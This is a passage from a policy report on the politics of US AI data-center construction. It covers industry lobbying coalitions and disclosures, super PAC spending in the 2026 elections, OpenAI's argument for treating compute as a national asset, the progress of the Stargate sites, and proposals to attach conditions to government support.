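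The AI Infrastructure Coalition has a broader membership. Kyrsten Sinema, a former independent senator from Arizona, and Garret Graves, a former Republican congressman from Louisiana, launched it in November 2025 with the backing of the lobbying firm Hogan Lovells. Axios' *AI Infrastructure Coalition launches to push pro-AI policies* lists its members:

- Google, Meta, Microsoft and Cisco
- the data-center firms QTS and Digital Realty
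- the power companies Duke Energy, Entergy, NextEra, PG&E and Pinnacle West
- ExxonMobil
- Corning and Lumen, which supply optical fiber and network connections
- Andreessen Horowitz

Sinema and Graves said they would promote Trump's AI Action Plan and resist growing scrutiny of the industry. They described the goal as winning a race against China. A month later, Miller reported that a new AI trade group, probably this one, was giving members of Congress talking points and organizing field trips to data centers.

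Energy companies work through a separate group, the American Energy + AI Initiative. It is run by the Hamm Institute for American Energy at Oklahoma State University, named for the oil billionaire Harold Hamm, and CGCN Group, a Washington lobbying firm. On 13 November 2025 the initiative met Energy Secretary Chris Wright and the deputy interior secretary at the Washington offices of GE Vernova, which makes gas turbines. *Energy alliance huddles with Trump officials on powering AI* (Bravender, 2025) reports that the initiative wanted to influence the overhaul of permitting and federal rules. Wright had sent FERC his proposal on large loads three weeks earlier and already agreed with much of what the group wanted on that subject.

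The newest group, the American Infrastructure Alliance, formed in September 2026, after the politics had turned against data centers. OpenAI, SoftBank, Blackstone and QTS started it with the IBEW and the unions of plumbers and pipefitters, sheet metal workers, iron workers and insulators. It called itself the first nationwide coalition of labor and business of its kind (American Infrastructure Alliance, 2026). It offers to help state and local officials write standards for data centers in 2027, and hopes that in return they won't pass moratoriums. Its first campaigns are in Texas, Georgia, Ohio, Iowa, Pennsylvania, Indiana and South Carolina.

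The alliance's own poll in Ohio found that 67 percent of respondents viewed data centers unfavorably and 18 percent favorably. Those numbers reversed when the question included pledges to keep electricity costs low, create jobs and generate tax revenue. But the poll told respondents to assume these pledges, and Ohioans may not believe them when a company makes them. The pledges also indicate what the alliance expects to bargain over, and none concerns what AI models can do or who trains them.

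### What lobbying disclosures show

Organizations that lobby the federal government must report their spending and the subjects they raised every quarter. Cama reports that POLITICO reviewed the filings for April to June 2026 and found more than 200 entities that had lobbied on data centers, up from fewer than 100 in the same quarter of 2025. About three dozen listed the Ratepayer Protection Act, which would direct states to consider new rules to keep data centers from raising other customers' bills. More than 20 reported lobbying on executive branch action, including FERC's large-load proceeding.

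Not all of these 200 entities belong to the coalition. They include the Sierra Club, which wants data centers to disclose more about their power and water use, and Food & Water Watch, which supports a moratorium and reported spending less than $5,000. The count measures how many organizations took an interest in federal policy on data centers, and that number clearly rose.

In an earlier review, *Utility and AI interests are spending millions lobbying Congress*, Larreal, Dayak and Lozada examined the lobbying spending reported in filings for the last quarter of 2025.

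| Organization | All federal lobbying, October to December 2025 | Related subjects it reported |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | More than $4 million | Data centers, grid modernization, energy production |
| Google | $3.4 million | Foreign data centers, the electricity grid |
| Edison Electric Institute (private utilities) | $2.33 million | Data center issues in general |
| Oracle | More than $2 million | Power generation for AI data centers |
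| OpenAI | More than $1 million | Data centers, cloud infrastructure |
| Data Center Coalition | More than $500,000 | Data centers |
| Exelon (utility) | $460,000 | Power supply, reliability, growth in data-center load |
| American Electric Power (utility) | $360,000 | Data centers, among other subjects |
| Bloom Energy (fuel cells) | $330,000 | Getting power to data centers |

The dollar figures cover every subject an organization lobbied on, because companies don't break out their costs by issue. Amazon's $4 million, for example, includes lobbying unrelated to data centers. Issue One's *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026) likewise counts all subjects in its total of $41.8 million for 11 large technology firms and their trade associations in the first half of 2026. Counting only spending reported specifically as data-center lobbying can also mislead.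 Larreal and colleagues found only $50,000 reported that way by the Data Center Coalition, which exists to represent data centers.

The filings also don't have to include which side a lobbyist took or which officials they met. Meta, Google and the Edison Electric Institute all reported lobbying on the Ratepayer Protection Act, but their reports don't show whether each supported it. When Larreal and colleagues asked Exelon whom it had lobbied in Congress, its spokesperson didn't answer.

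It is hardest to establish whether any of this lobbying worked. Cama concludes that it had not kept officials from acting on data centers, but was at least holding off a national moratorium. The claim about the moratorium is difficult to test because, although no congressional leader of either party had endorsed one, they may have had reasons unrelated to the lobbying. The Trump administration also prioritized permits and grid access from early on, so the filings can't show whether lobbyists persuaded it or it already agreed with them.

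### Sinema in Chandler

Federal disclosures also leave out lobbying of city councils, whose approval is often the most important one developers need. One such effort, in the Phoenix suburb of Chandler, Arizona, is unusually well documented because Phoenix New Times obtained emails about it through a public records request.

Chandler already had ten data centers, and in 2022 it restricted where companies could build more, after complaints that they were noisy and created few jobs. Active Infrastructure, a New York developer, bought a site with an empty office building for $20 million in 2024. It wanted the city to rezone the land for a data center of about 422,000 square feet and five other buildings for offices and support. It hired Hogan Lovells, where Sinema is a senior adviser. For most of a year, she wrote to city staff and council members and arranged private meetings, according to Phoenix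 New Times' *Thumbs down*.

In October 2025 she made the case in public to the planning commission and the council. She introduced herself as a founder of the AI Infrastructure Coalition and said she was working "hand in glove with the Trump administration". She told the commission that Chandler could still decide how and when data centers came, but "when federal preemption comes, we'll no longer have that privilege". The city's planning staff had advised against the rezoning, but the commission backed it and passed it to the council.

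Video of Sinema's appearance then spread online. The council chamber had been mostly empty when she spoke in October, but residents filled it for the vote on 11 December. By that afternoon the city had received 256 written comments against the project and ten in favor. Sinema did not attend, and the council rejected the rezoning by seven votes to none.

Council members gave several reasons for rejecting the data center. Jeff Zygler, the developer's chief executive, told the mayor that the data center itself would employ 50 to 80 people, in a corridor that the city plan reserves for employers with many skilled jobs. Matt Orlando, who had earlier been eager to meet Sinema, said the city could deal with the water and noise, but he saw no "viable business case" for a $2.5 billion project that might take six years to finish. OD Harris said voters had followed him around the grocery store telling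 him to vote no. Vice Mayor Christine Ellis recalled asking Sinema "what's in it for Chandler?" (Plautz 2025, *Arizona city rejects data center after AI lobbying push*).

Several residents told Phoenix New Times that they first heard of the project from the video and that Sinema's warning had angered them. A few interviews outside a council meeting aren't enough to show that she caused the project's defeat. The project needed an exception to rules that the city had adopted three years earlier, for much the same reasons that council members gave that night for voting no. Still, her lobbying got her meetings but no votes, even though Axios' *Chandler's data center vote triggers national progressive praise* (2025) describes the council as controlled by pro-business moderates.

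Events also went against her prediction about preemption. On the day of the vote, Trump signed an executive order against state laws on AI models, but Plautz notes that it specifically exempted state rules on data centers and other physical infrastructure. Trump's July 2025 order on permitting had not changed local zoning either.

### Leading the Future and the 2026 elections

Part of the coalition has tried to influence who writes the rules through Leading the Future, a network of super PACs started in August 2025 that supports light regulation of AI under one national law. Super PACs are political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, each gave the network $25 million, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*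 (Stan, 2026). Brockman and his wife, Anna, are also among the largest donors. The network has one arm for each party, Think Big for Democrats and American Mission for Republicans.

Its nonprofit offshoot, Build American AI, runs issue ads and doesn't have to name its donors. It first argued that the federal government, not the states, should regulate AI. In August 2026, when it had about $50 million, it turned to defending data centers in Kansas, Ohio and Wisconsin, according to Axios' *AI advocacy group launches data center push in battleground states*. It also announced a super PAC for the same purpose, Building the Future, which began running ads in mid-October and spent $2.5 million, according to Citation Needed, a newsletter that tracks tech companies' campaign money.

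By then Build American AI was recommending Texas as a model, although Governor Greg Abbott had just paused new grid approvals there and demanded that companies pay for their own infrastructure. Like the American Infrastructure Alliance, Build American AI had concluded that the industry would have to make concessions on costs.

Leading the Future said early on that it had raised $100 million. Citation Needed counts $80.8 million in contributions and $37.6 million in independent expenditures, meaning ads and other direct spending for or against candidates. Much of the remaining money is harder to trace. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) reports that the network sent more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, and that a watchdog group alleges this broke disclosure rules.

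Leading the Future's largest fight was the June 2026 Democratic primary in New York's 12th congressional district, where Alex Bores, a state legislator who had co-written New York's AI safety law, ran against Micah Lasher and others. Leading the Future spent $8.16 million against Bores, according to Transformer's *Think Big* (2026). Public First, a rival network that draws on money from Anthropic and its executives and wants stronger safeguards, spent more than that to support him. Together they spent $21.3 million on this race, out of $50.7 million in all the primaries, according to calculations from federal records in Sledge's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026). Leading the Future succeeded in defeating Bores, who came second, but Lasher, the winner, had also campaigned on AI safety.

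The network was more cautious in the general election. According to Stan, it spent about $10 million, mostly on seats its candidates were sure to win. Sledge found that only 5 percent of direct spending by AI super PACs on both sides had gone to contested general-election races by late October. The biggest exception was the Senate race in South Carolina, where Leading the Future backed the Republican Darline Graham. Stan puts the spending at $4.8 million, and White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, counts nearly $4.1 million of AI money. Graham lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline". Laurie Buckhout also lost in North Carolina, after the network had spent $509,000 to help her through a primary.

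A super PAC can report a high win rate if it mostly backs safe candidates. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, found that candidates backed by Fairshake, the cryptocurrency super PAC network whose methods Leading the Future copied, won all 74 races in which they were favorites and 10 of the 18 competitive ones. White also found that the side backed by crypto and AI money lost nine of the first twelve competitive general-election races called, and that $74.7 million had gone to the losing candidates. That total is weak evidence about Leading the Future, because $64 million of it was crypto money spent on the Ohio Senate race.

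Democrats also did well nearly everywhere in November, winning Senate seats in Texas, Kansas and Iowa, so Graham might have lost even without the AI industry's involvement. The results are even harder to read as verdicts on AI because some of the network's ads appealed to partisan loyalties. In *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, Koltai (2026) examined more than 300 video campaigns and found one praising a Utah Democrat for having "fought back against MAGA" and another promoting a Texas Republican as a "MAGA warrior".

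The money may have had more effect on politicians who never became targets. A legislator who saw $8 million spent against Bores might decide not to sponsor a reporting rule, and no campaign filing would record that decision. But a year of poor results has weakened the threat. Even Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Leading the Future still has just over $20 million for the next round.

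### Where the members' interests conflict

The sharpest conflict is over who pays for the grid. Suppose a utility builds a $200 million line and substation for one data center. If regulators spread the cost over all customers, the data center pays a small share and households pay most of the rest. If they assign the whole cost to the data center, its owner pays even if it later leaves. The utility can earn its return either way, but spreading the cost angers customers, and assigning it to the data center leaves the utility dependent on a single company. The Edison Electric Institute told Larreal and colleagues that it wants to protect Americans from "cost shifts", which in practice means charging data centers more.

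After the November elections, the Data Center Coalition's position was that its members pay their own way for power but that lawmakers should not single them out, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Data Center Coalition's Josh Levi Manages a New Political Reality* (2026). It had opposed the Ratepayer Protection Act for that reason after lawmakers rewrote the bill to cover only data centers. The argument has some merit, because a steel mill and a data center that draw the same power at the same hours need much the same wires. But few places have many steel mills waiting to connect, and utilities are asking for new rules because of the data centers.

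Google and Nvidia are trying to reduce the cost of grid upgrades. In September 2026 they joined Emerald AI, a startup whose software adjusts a data center's power use, in a coalition to promote flexible demand (Harder, 2026, *Tech giants launch flexible-power coalition for data centers*). Utilities size the grid for the few hours of highest demand in a year, so a data center that uses less power in those hours requires fewer upgrades. This suits a company that can pause a training run or move work to another site, but a developer whose tenants have paid for uninterrupted power has less flexibility to offer.

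Coalition members split along different lines over data centers that generate their own power. Senator Cotton's DATA Act would exempt off-grid power systems from most federal regulation. That would help developers and bring gas producers and turbine makers more customers, but utilities would lose electricity sales and the chance to invest in new lines. The GRID Act, from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would go further and require new data centers to build their own generation, though it has made little progress. Some utilities have found a way to profit from on-site power. American Electric Power has agreed to a $2.65 billion deal with Bloom Energy for fuel cells, which turn natural gas into electricity without burning it.

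ExxonMobil and NextEra both belong to the AI Infrastructure Coalition, but ExxonMobil sells natural gas and NextEra is one of the country's largest builders of wind and solar farms. The Trump administration favors gas. Hyperscalers buy a lot of wind and solar power and have climate targets, but they will also use gas if it is available sooner. The gas and renewable industries both backed the permitting act, but they will compete again when agencies decide which power plants to approve.

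## The case for treating compute as a national asset

Despite their conflicting interests, most of the coalition's members give a similar reason why government should help. They describe domestic compute as a strategic resource, like oil or electricity, that the country has to expand. OpenAI has set out this national-asset framing at particular length, in papers that go back to September 2024. Its argument comes down to three premises and a conclusion:

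1. The country that leads in AI will be economically and militarily stronger than its rivals.
2. Compute largely decides which country leads.
3. In the United States, scarce power and slow permits limit how much compute companies can build.
4. The government should therefore remove those limits.

### The argument in its strongest form

The claim about AI leadership relies on a comparison with electricity, which changed nearly every industry. If AI does the same, the country with the best models will have more productive firms, faster science and a stronger military. Lehane (2026), OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, told the leaders of Congress that frontier systems can "shape the balance of global power". His most concrete example is cybersecurity. A model that finds software flaws helps both attackers and defenders, so whoever has it first can break in, or make repairs, before the other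 side catches up. OpenAI (2025) added a political reason in a May 2025 submission to the Energy Department, calling AI too powerful a technology "to be led and shaped by autocrats".

Compute matters to AI leadership because developers need it both to train models and to run them. In 2020, OpenAI researchers popularized "scaling laws", the finding that models improve predictably as developers use more compute and data. Demand for running models is also growing fast. OpenAI's *Electrons Are Destiny* (2025) reported that ChatGPT's message volume was doubling every eight months, which would multiply it by eight in two years. A country without enough compute would have to ration the use of AI models, even those its own researchers had invented.

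The evidence that power limits compute is the easiest to check. Cleanview, a firm that tracks energy projects, reported in its June 2026 analysis *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More* that the wait to connect a data center in Northern Virginia had grown from two years to as much as seven, and that Ohio's biggest utility had stopped taking requests for a time. Lehane (2025) cites a Midwestern transmission line that took 13 years to complete, and waits of more than two years for critical equipment. In 2024 OpenAI estimated that about 1,300 gigawatts of solar, wind and storage projects were waiting to connect to the grid, slightly more than the combined capacity of all the country's power plants. Developers abandon many such projects, so the backlog overstates how much capacity faster approval would add.

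The best reason to act before anyone is sure that demand will last is that power lines and large data centers take years to build, while models improve within months. If officials wait until they can prove that the country is short of compute, they will be years late in fixing the shortage.

### OpenAI's papers, 2024 to 2026

OpenAI's *Infrastructure is Destiny* (2024) introduced the company's slogan and argued that America led in AI because of earlier decisions to install broadband. Two months later, in a blueprint dated 13 November 2024, OpenAI (2024) proposed "AI Economic Zones" with faster permits, a law to expand power transmission on the scale of the interstate highways, and government commitments to buy energy from new projects. A developer with a guaranteed buyer can borrow more cheaply because the lender knows that someone will pay. OpenAI wrote that the projects, though privately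 funded, would serve the public as "strategic national assets".

That first blueprint also suggested that states could require companies to share some of the new compute with public universities in return for subsidies.

OpenAI's *Ideas to Power Democratic AI* (June 2025) proposed an "American AI Leadership Reserve", citing the Strategic Petroleum Reserve, the government's emergency stock of oil. The reserve would consist of long-term contracts for compute, which would reassure investors in data centers and power plants. OpenAI also suggested using national-security waivers to speed up environmental reviews and creating local trusts to give residents a share of a project's profits, as Alaska does with its oil revenue.

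*Electrons Are Destiny* followed in September and concentrated on electricity. OpenAI reported that China had added 429 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024, more than eight gigawatts a week and about a third of all American capacity. It called the difference between the two countries the "electron gap". The company endorsed the SPEED Act, the House permitting bill, and made two more contentious requests:

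- **Loan guarantees for AI companies that buy American-made chips.** If a borrower defaults on a guaranteed loan, the government pays the lender, so the lender charges less interest and taxpayers carry the risk.
- **Priority for equipment under the Defense Production Act.** The government can use this law, the same one behind Biden's reporting requirements, to make suppliers fill certain orders first. OpenAI wanted priority for gas turbines, transformers and other scarce parts. While factories are at full capacity, another customer would have to wait longer for each part that a data center received early.

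On 27 October 2025, Lehane wrote to Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology director, asking for a national target of 100 gigawatts of new energy capacity a year. He said the United States had added 51 gigawatts in 2024, so the target would roughly double the pace. It was also meant to cover ordinary demand growth and the replacement of old plants. A year earlier, he had estimated that the AI industry would need about 50 gigawatts in total by 2030, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI ‘Blueprint’ Calls on US to ‘Act Big’ on AI*. Five years at the target rate would add 500 gigawatts, so most of the new capacity would serve customers other than AI companies unless his estimate had risen greatly.

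The figures of 429 and 51 gigawatts also measure only capacity, the most that plants can produce at one moment. Much of what both countries added was solar and wind, which produce far less over a year than gas or nuclear plants of the same capacity. The figures show that China builds faster, but not how many data centers either country could run.

Lehane asked the government to "step back" in some areas and "lean in" in others. Stepping back meant faster environmental reviews and quicker grid connections, especially for data centers that can use less power when supply is short. Leaning in meant providing grants and loans, creating a reserve of copper and other materials, and extending the tax credit for chip factories to AI data centers and makers of grid equipment. That credit is worth 35 percent of qualifying investment, so it could be worth $10.5 billion on a $30 billion site if all the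 spending qualified. OpenAI called electrons "the new oil" in a public summary of the letter, *Seizing the AI opportunity* (2025).

In a letter dated 26 May 2026, Lehane wrote to the Republican and Democratic leaders of both chambers of Congress about a "strategic compute shortage." The letter is narrower than the earlier papers and concerns his worry that the government itself lacked the chips, data centers and technicians to run advanced models for national security. He wanted this compute to be dedicated, secure, regularly renewed and under government control. He cited a New York Times report that the White House had approved $9 billion for spy agencies to catch up on AI, and argued that a single round of funding would not be enough. He named no sum, bill or agency, and asked only that Congress and the administration work out the best way to fix the shortage.

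Lehane again compared compute to the petroleum reserve but conceded that the two differ. One difference is that oil keeps for decades, while a chip loses much of its value within a few years even if unused. A compute reserve would need constant replacement, and leaving it idle would be wasteful. The comparison works better for machines that agencies use every day and can redirect in an emergency. It barely applies to private data centers, which the government can't redirect in the same way.

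OpenAI has called private data centers, the country's electricity, and the government's own computers "strategic." The case for calling one of them strategic doesn't necessarily apply to the others. For example, an intelligence agency may badly need a secure cluster even if the country already has plenty of commercial data centers.

### Stargate

The best-known project to come from this framing is Stargate, which OpenAI's partners announced with Trump at the White House on 21 January 2025, the day after he revoked Biden's order on AI reporting. OpenAI's *Announcing The Stargate Project* (2025) described a new company that intended to invest $500 billion in American data centers over four years, starting with $100 billion immediately. The first investors were OpenAI, SoftBank, the software and cloud company Oracle, and MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment firm. SoftBank was responsible for the finances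 and OpenAI for operations. Microsoft, Nvidia and the chip designer Arm joined as technology partners.

OpenAI promised that Stargate would create hundreds of thousands of jobs and provide "a strategic capability to protect the national security of America and its allies". Trump promised "colossal data centers" and more than 100,000 jobs "almost immediately", according to Just Security. Workers had begun clearing land for the first site, in Abilene, Texas, in mid-2024, before Stargate adopted the project.

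Although the announcement described the new company as a builder, by February 2026 it had hired no staff and was developing no data centers, according to The Information (summarized in The Decoder's *Stargate's $500 billion AI infrastructure project reportedly stalls over unresolved disputes*). The partners had argued over who would do what. OpenAI then tried to build its own sites, but lenders wouldn't finance billion-dollar projects for a company with heavy losses. OpenAI turned to separate deals with Oracle and others, and now calls Stargate an "umbrella" for its compute strategy (Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI has effectively abandoned first-party Stargate data centers*).

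At Abilene, for example, the developer Crusoe constructed the buildings, Oracle owns the chips, and OpenAI uses them. The $500 billion is therefore best understood as a spending target for many companies, each with its own lenders. Oracle said in November 2026 that it had secured all the financing for its current round of investment, including the OpenAI contract, according to the Russian trade site ServerNews (*Oracle насобирала деньги на расширение ИИ-инфраструктуры OpenAI*, 2026).

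Epoch AI is a research group that tracks data centers through satellite images and company filings. Its survey *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) found seven American sites in April 2026. The capacities below are its estimates of each site's total power, including cooling.

| Site | Planned capacity | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|
| Abilene, Texas | 1.2 GW | Six of eight buildings delivered by September 2026; the last two probably running by November |
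| Shackelford County, Texas | 2.0 GW | Under construction; first building expected in August 2027 |
| Doña Ana County, New Mexico | 2.2 GW | Under construction; power supply delayed |
| Milam County, Texas | 1.2 GW | Under construction; expected to be complete at the end of 2028 |
| Port Washington, Wisconsin | 1.3 GW | Under construction in April 2026; expected in late 2028 |
| Saline Township, Michigan | 1.4 GW | Under construction in May 2026; expected in late 2028 |
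| Lordstown, Ohio | Under 0.3 GW | Some land cleared by April 2026; no completion date |

Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* puts the Abilene data center's computing power at about a million H100 chips, its cost at $31.2 billion, and its power draw at 824 megawatts, not counting cooling. If a fast network joins all its buildings, the site has about ten times the computing power at which Biden's order required owners to report a cluster. Epoch AI ranks it third in power draw among known AI data centers, behind SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis and the site Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana.

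Abilene is also the only one of the seven known to be running. In his October 2025 letter, Lehane said Stargate had nearly seven gigawatts of planned capacity and was on course to secure its full ten "ahead of schedule". At the time, roughly a tenth of a gigawatt was operating. OpenAI's *Stargate Community*, published in January 2026, gives the company's goal as ten gigawatts by 2029. OpenAI could still meet that goal, since most of the other sites are due to be finished in 2028, but there is little room for further delays.

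Project Jupiter, the New Mexico site, has the most visible trouble. In March 2026 the state's land office blocked a pipeline that would have supplied it with gas. In September Oracle gave the developer a force majeure notice over delays in securing power (BNN Bloomberg's *Oracle triggers ‘force majeure’ on data centre project over power delays* (2026)). Such a notice invokes a contract clause that excuses a company from obligations it can't meet because of events outside its control. Oracle wanted to avoid paying rent if the planned 2028 opening slipped, but said it was not leaving the project, according to Free Press Journal's *Oracle Invokes Force Majeure On Massive New Mexico AI Data Center Project*. By mid-October the project faced another delayed permit proceeding, according to Searchlight New Mexico's *Oracle touts Project Jupiter benefits during tour as wrangling over power continues*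 (2026).

OpenAI has added sites outside the original seven. The largest is on and around a former uranium plant in Pike County, Ohio, partly on Energy Department land. In August 2026 OpenAI agreed to lease about eight gigawatts of capacity there for 20 years, nearly ten times what Abilene has. The first 800 megawatts should be ready in 2028, and construction would continue until 2032.

SoftBank's subsidiary SB Energy will own the campus and plans a $33 billion power plant for it. Nvidia, whose chips the campus will use, is supporting the credit for the first 4.25 gigawatts. It has also reportedly agreed to cover SB Energy's losses if OpenAI drops the lease and no other tenant appears, paying up to $105 billion if the site has to be sold (Deutscher (2026), in *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy*). SB Energy had hoped to raise money through a public share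 sale that autumn but postponed it. Another OpenAI project, a $20 billion data center near the Georgia coast, had trouble with its utility the same month, according to Skibell (2026), in *OpenAI forced to delay plans for $20B data center in Georgia*.

### What delayed construction

Stargate's history supports the claim that power limits compute, though permits explain only part of the delay. Permits were hardly an obstacle at Abilene, where Texas took six days to approve Crusoe's application to build a 360-megawatt gas plant. Crusoe finished the site's first two buildings in about a year, faster than any other project Cleanview has measured.

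The later problems were mostly with equipment. Buyers of the most efficient gas turbines faced waits of up to seven years, and the three main manufacturers chose not to expand production much, so Crusoe bought smaller turbines derived from jet engines. The Abilene site went offline for days at a time during its first winter because of problems with power and cooling equipment, and later buildings fell behind schedule. Generating its own power also raised the site's cost to $19.2 billion per gigawatt, excluding chips, compared with a typical $9 billion to $11 billion for an empty data center on the grid. Amazon's Indiana site, which uses grid power, passed one gigawatt in March 2026, when Abilene had about a fifth of that.

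Faster permits would help most in places like New Mexico, where projects lack approvals. They wouldn't supply turbines or persuade a lender to finance a company that is losing money. Projects across the country face the same mix of problems. According to a Financial Times article described in Korean by 정 (2026), in *美 AI 데이터센터 건설 차질 늘어⋯전력난·자금 부담 탓*, at least 47 large American projects were delayed, withdrawn or refused approval in 2026 because of financing costs as well as problems with power and permits.

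### Jobs, security and construction abroad

Supporters also argue that the buildout will bring back American industry. According to an internal OpenAI analysis, the first $1 trillion invested in AI infrastructure could add more than 5 percent to GDP over three years. GDP includes construction spending, so some of that increase would be the construction itself. OpenAI also expects to need about 20 percent of the country's existing workforce in skilled trades, such as specialized electrical work, for its own plans over five years. That demand would benefit electricians, but unless many more people train for the trade, fewer would be available to wire houses and factories.

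The Pike County campus would create 35,000 construction jobs over six years and 2,500 permanent ones, a small permanent workforce for a site that may hold hundreds of billions of dollars' worth of chips. If the buildout does revive industry, most of the lasting jobs will probably be in the factories that make transformers, turbines and servers. The Lordstown site, for example, is mainly a plant for making AI servers and other data-center equipment. This argument therefore favors supporting manufacturers more than data centers.

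The security and science argument is easier to connect to a specific need. Lehane cites Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory. Because the laboratory already had the machine, its researchers could run o3, OpenAI's leading reasoning model at the time, on national-security work as soon as they had access to it. He also notes that an OpenAI model disproved a central conjecture in discrete geometry in May 2026. If government scientists and network defenders can use such models only on secure machines, they need those machines in advance. But a few secure clusters would meet this need, and they would require only a tiny fraction of 100 gigawatts a year.

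Another argument is that obstacles at home will push construction abroad. OpenAI wrote in its 2024 blueprint that $175 billion in global funds was waiting to be invested in infrastructure, and that the money would go to China-backed projects if American-backed ones didn't attract it. A stronger version of the argument concerns regulation. A data center remains under the laws of its host country for decades. If strict American rules drove a large cluster overseas, Washington would lose the investment and much of its power to inspect the cluster.

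How plausible this is depends on the rule. The reporting rule the Commerce Department proposed in 2024 would have taken companies so little time that it would hardly have affected where they built a $30 billion site. A cap that prohibited the site would force its owner to build elsewhere or not build at all. So far the largest sites have stayed in America despite long waits for power. Only three of the roughly 60 largest AI data centers in operation or under construction are in China, according to Liang (2026) in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*.

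### Faster permits without subsidies

Some who want faster construction could still reject most of OpenAI's other requests. Free-market institutes such as the Cato Institute have long argued for lighter environmental review and against industrial subsidies, including those for chip factories. On this view, the government should stop preventing people from building power plants, data centers, housing and pipelines at their own expense, and it doesn't need to decide whether compute is strategic to do so.

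This position accepts the parts of Lehane's letter that call for less government involvement and rejects those that call for more. Its advantage is that if AI turns out to be less profitable than investors expect, companies that built too much would lose their own money, whereas taxpayers would share the loss under the loan guarantees OpenAI proposed. Its supporters would also object to priority under the Defense Production Act, because officials would decide which buyers get electrical transformers first.

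The position's weakness is that private investors may build too little of what benefits everyone. A transmission line between regions makes the whole grid more reliable, but its builder can't charge everyone who benefits. A private company also won't build a secure government cluster unless the government pays for it. These are reasons for public spending on some infrastructure, but not for helping AI companies buy chips.

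### Self-interest and the truth of the premises

OpenAI would profit from nearly everything it recommends. It would get cheaper loans, faster connections and, if agencies bought more compute, a larger market for its models. This doesn't make the premises false, but it is a reason to look for evidence that doesn't come from OpenAI. Some premises have more of that evidence than others.

The claim that power is scarce has the most support. Grid operators, utilities and rival companies all describe long waits for power, and Oracle described its own rent dispute as being about such delays.

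The claim that compute helps a developer lead also has good independent support. Competitors spend heavily on compute, and the researchers who proposed regulating AI through it relied on much the same idea. OpenAI seems to believe it in private as well. Denise Dresser, an OpenAI executive, told employees in a memo that the company's early purchases of compute gave it "a real structural advantage" over Anthropic. But Anthropic is also American, so helping OpenAI overtake it might benefit OpenAI a lot without adding to the country's lead.

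The claim that AI leadership will decide national power is the hardest to check because it is mostly a forecast. Officials of both parties have treated AI as important to defense, and its value in cybersecurity is already clear. It is less clear whether a lead of several months would last. A country also may not need to build the best models to benefit from them, since many countries grew rich with electrical technology they hadn't invented.

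Even if all three premises are true, they support some of OpenAI's requests much better than others. New transmission lines and quicker grid connections would add power no matter who used it. Loan guarantees for chip purchases mainly change who bears the loss if an AI company fails. Nvidia's promise to SB Energy shows that a private company will sometimes take on that risk, at least when it is also selling the chips. Supporters of a public guarantee have to explain why taxpayers should take it on instead.

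The premises also allow government to ask for something in return, and OpenAI no longer argues as if they didn't. On 5 November 2026, two days after the midterm elections, it promised to pay for its data centers' electricity and grid upgrades, to protect other customers if a project was canceled, and to stop asking local officials for broad secrecy agreements. It also proposed that lawmakers require developers to cover their electricity costs and limit their use of such agreements, according to *OpenAI makes new data center commitments, AI policy recommendations* (Deutscher, 2026).

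## The case for building with conditions attached

OpenAI's November promises cover electricity bills and secrecy agreements. Other supporters of the buildout think government should ask for more while companies still need its help. They want the United States to build quickly, but to reserve land, permits, grid connections and loans for developers that accept certain terms. The proposed terms include security standards, model tests, reports on compute and payment of grid costs, though supporters agree less about these than about the method. Biden tried a version of this with Executive Order 14141, which attached such terms to the use of federal land.

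### Who wants conditions, and which ones

The most detailed federal plan is *Special Compute Zones*, which the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, published early in 2025. The plan would have federal agencies speed up permits and help finance new power plants in zones for clusters of at least five gigawatts. In return, companies would have to protect their models against hackers working for foreign governments, above all China's. The institute reasons that AI companies are racing each other, so a company that spends heavily on security risks falling behind. If they all need help with power, the government can require the same security from all of them without putting any at a disadvantage.

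The institute wanted to tighten Biden's security terms and drop his clean-power requirement, because gas plants are quicker to build at scale. It did not propose making model testing a condition of help with construction.

Anthropic fits this position less closely, because it has supported both fast construction and stronger security without making either a condition of the other. In *Build AI in America* (2025), the company estimated that American AI would need at least 50 gigawatts by 2028 and asked for leases on federal land, faster environmental reviews and quicker grid connections. It wanted developers, not ratepayers, to pay for new transmission lines, but it proposed no duty to secure data centers, test models or report compute. Four months earlier, Anthropic (2025) had raised security in a letter to the White House science office. According to a summary, *Anthropic's submission to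 the White House's RFI on AI policy*, the company suggested security standards for clusters, with government purchasing rules as the incentive to exceed them.

*Why community benefit agreements are necessary for data centers* (2026), from the Washington think tank Brookings, recommends binding contracts between developers and the places where they build, covering jobs, taxes, water, noise and electricity costs. Brookings discloses that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft are donors and says they don't influence its authors' findings. In *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight* (July 2026), Brookings scholars Turner Lee and West argued for holding companies accountable instead of stopping construction.

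Center-left groups have also moved toward supporting construction with conditions, though with few details so far. Former Obama and Biden officials started the American Innovation Policy Forum in the summer of 2026 to write a national framework for AI. It launched without recommendations and planned to start briefing lawmakers in the fall, according to Axios' *Obama-Biden alumni launch AI policy initiative*. Climate Power, an advocacy group, urged Democrats to insist that technology companies pay their own way, use clean energy and give communities a "real say", according to Axios' *Climate group presses Dems to seize on data center backlash* (2026). Third Way, an older centrist group, called a moratorium "understandable" but "misguided", according to Acharya and Portuondo's *Centrist group* (2026). Third Way's *Electricity Affordability in the Age of AI* instead proposes standards on grid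 strain, cost sharing and transparency.

### How the exchange would work

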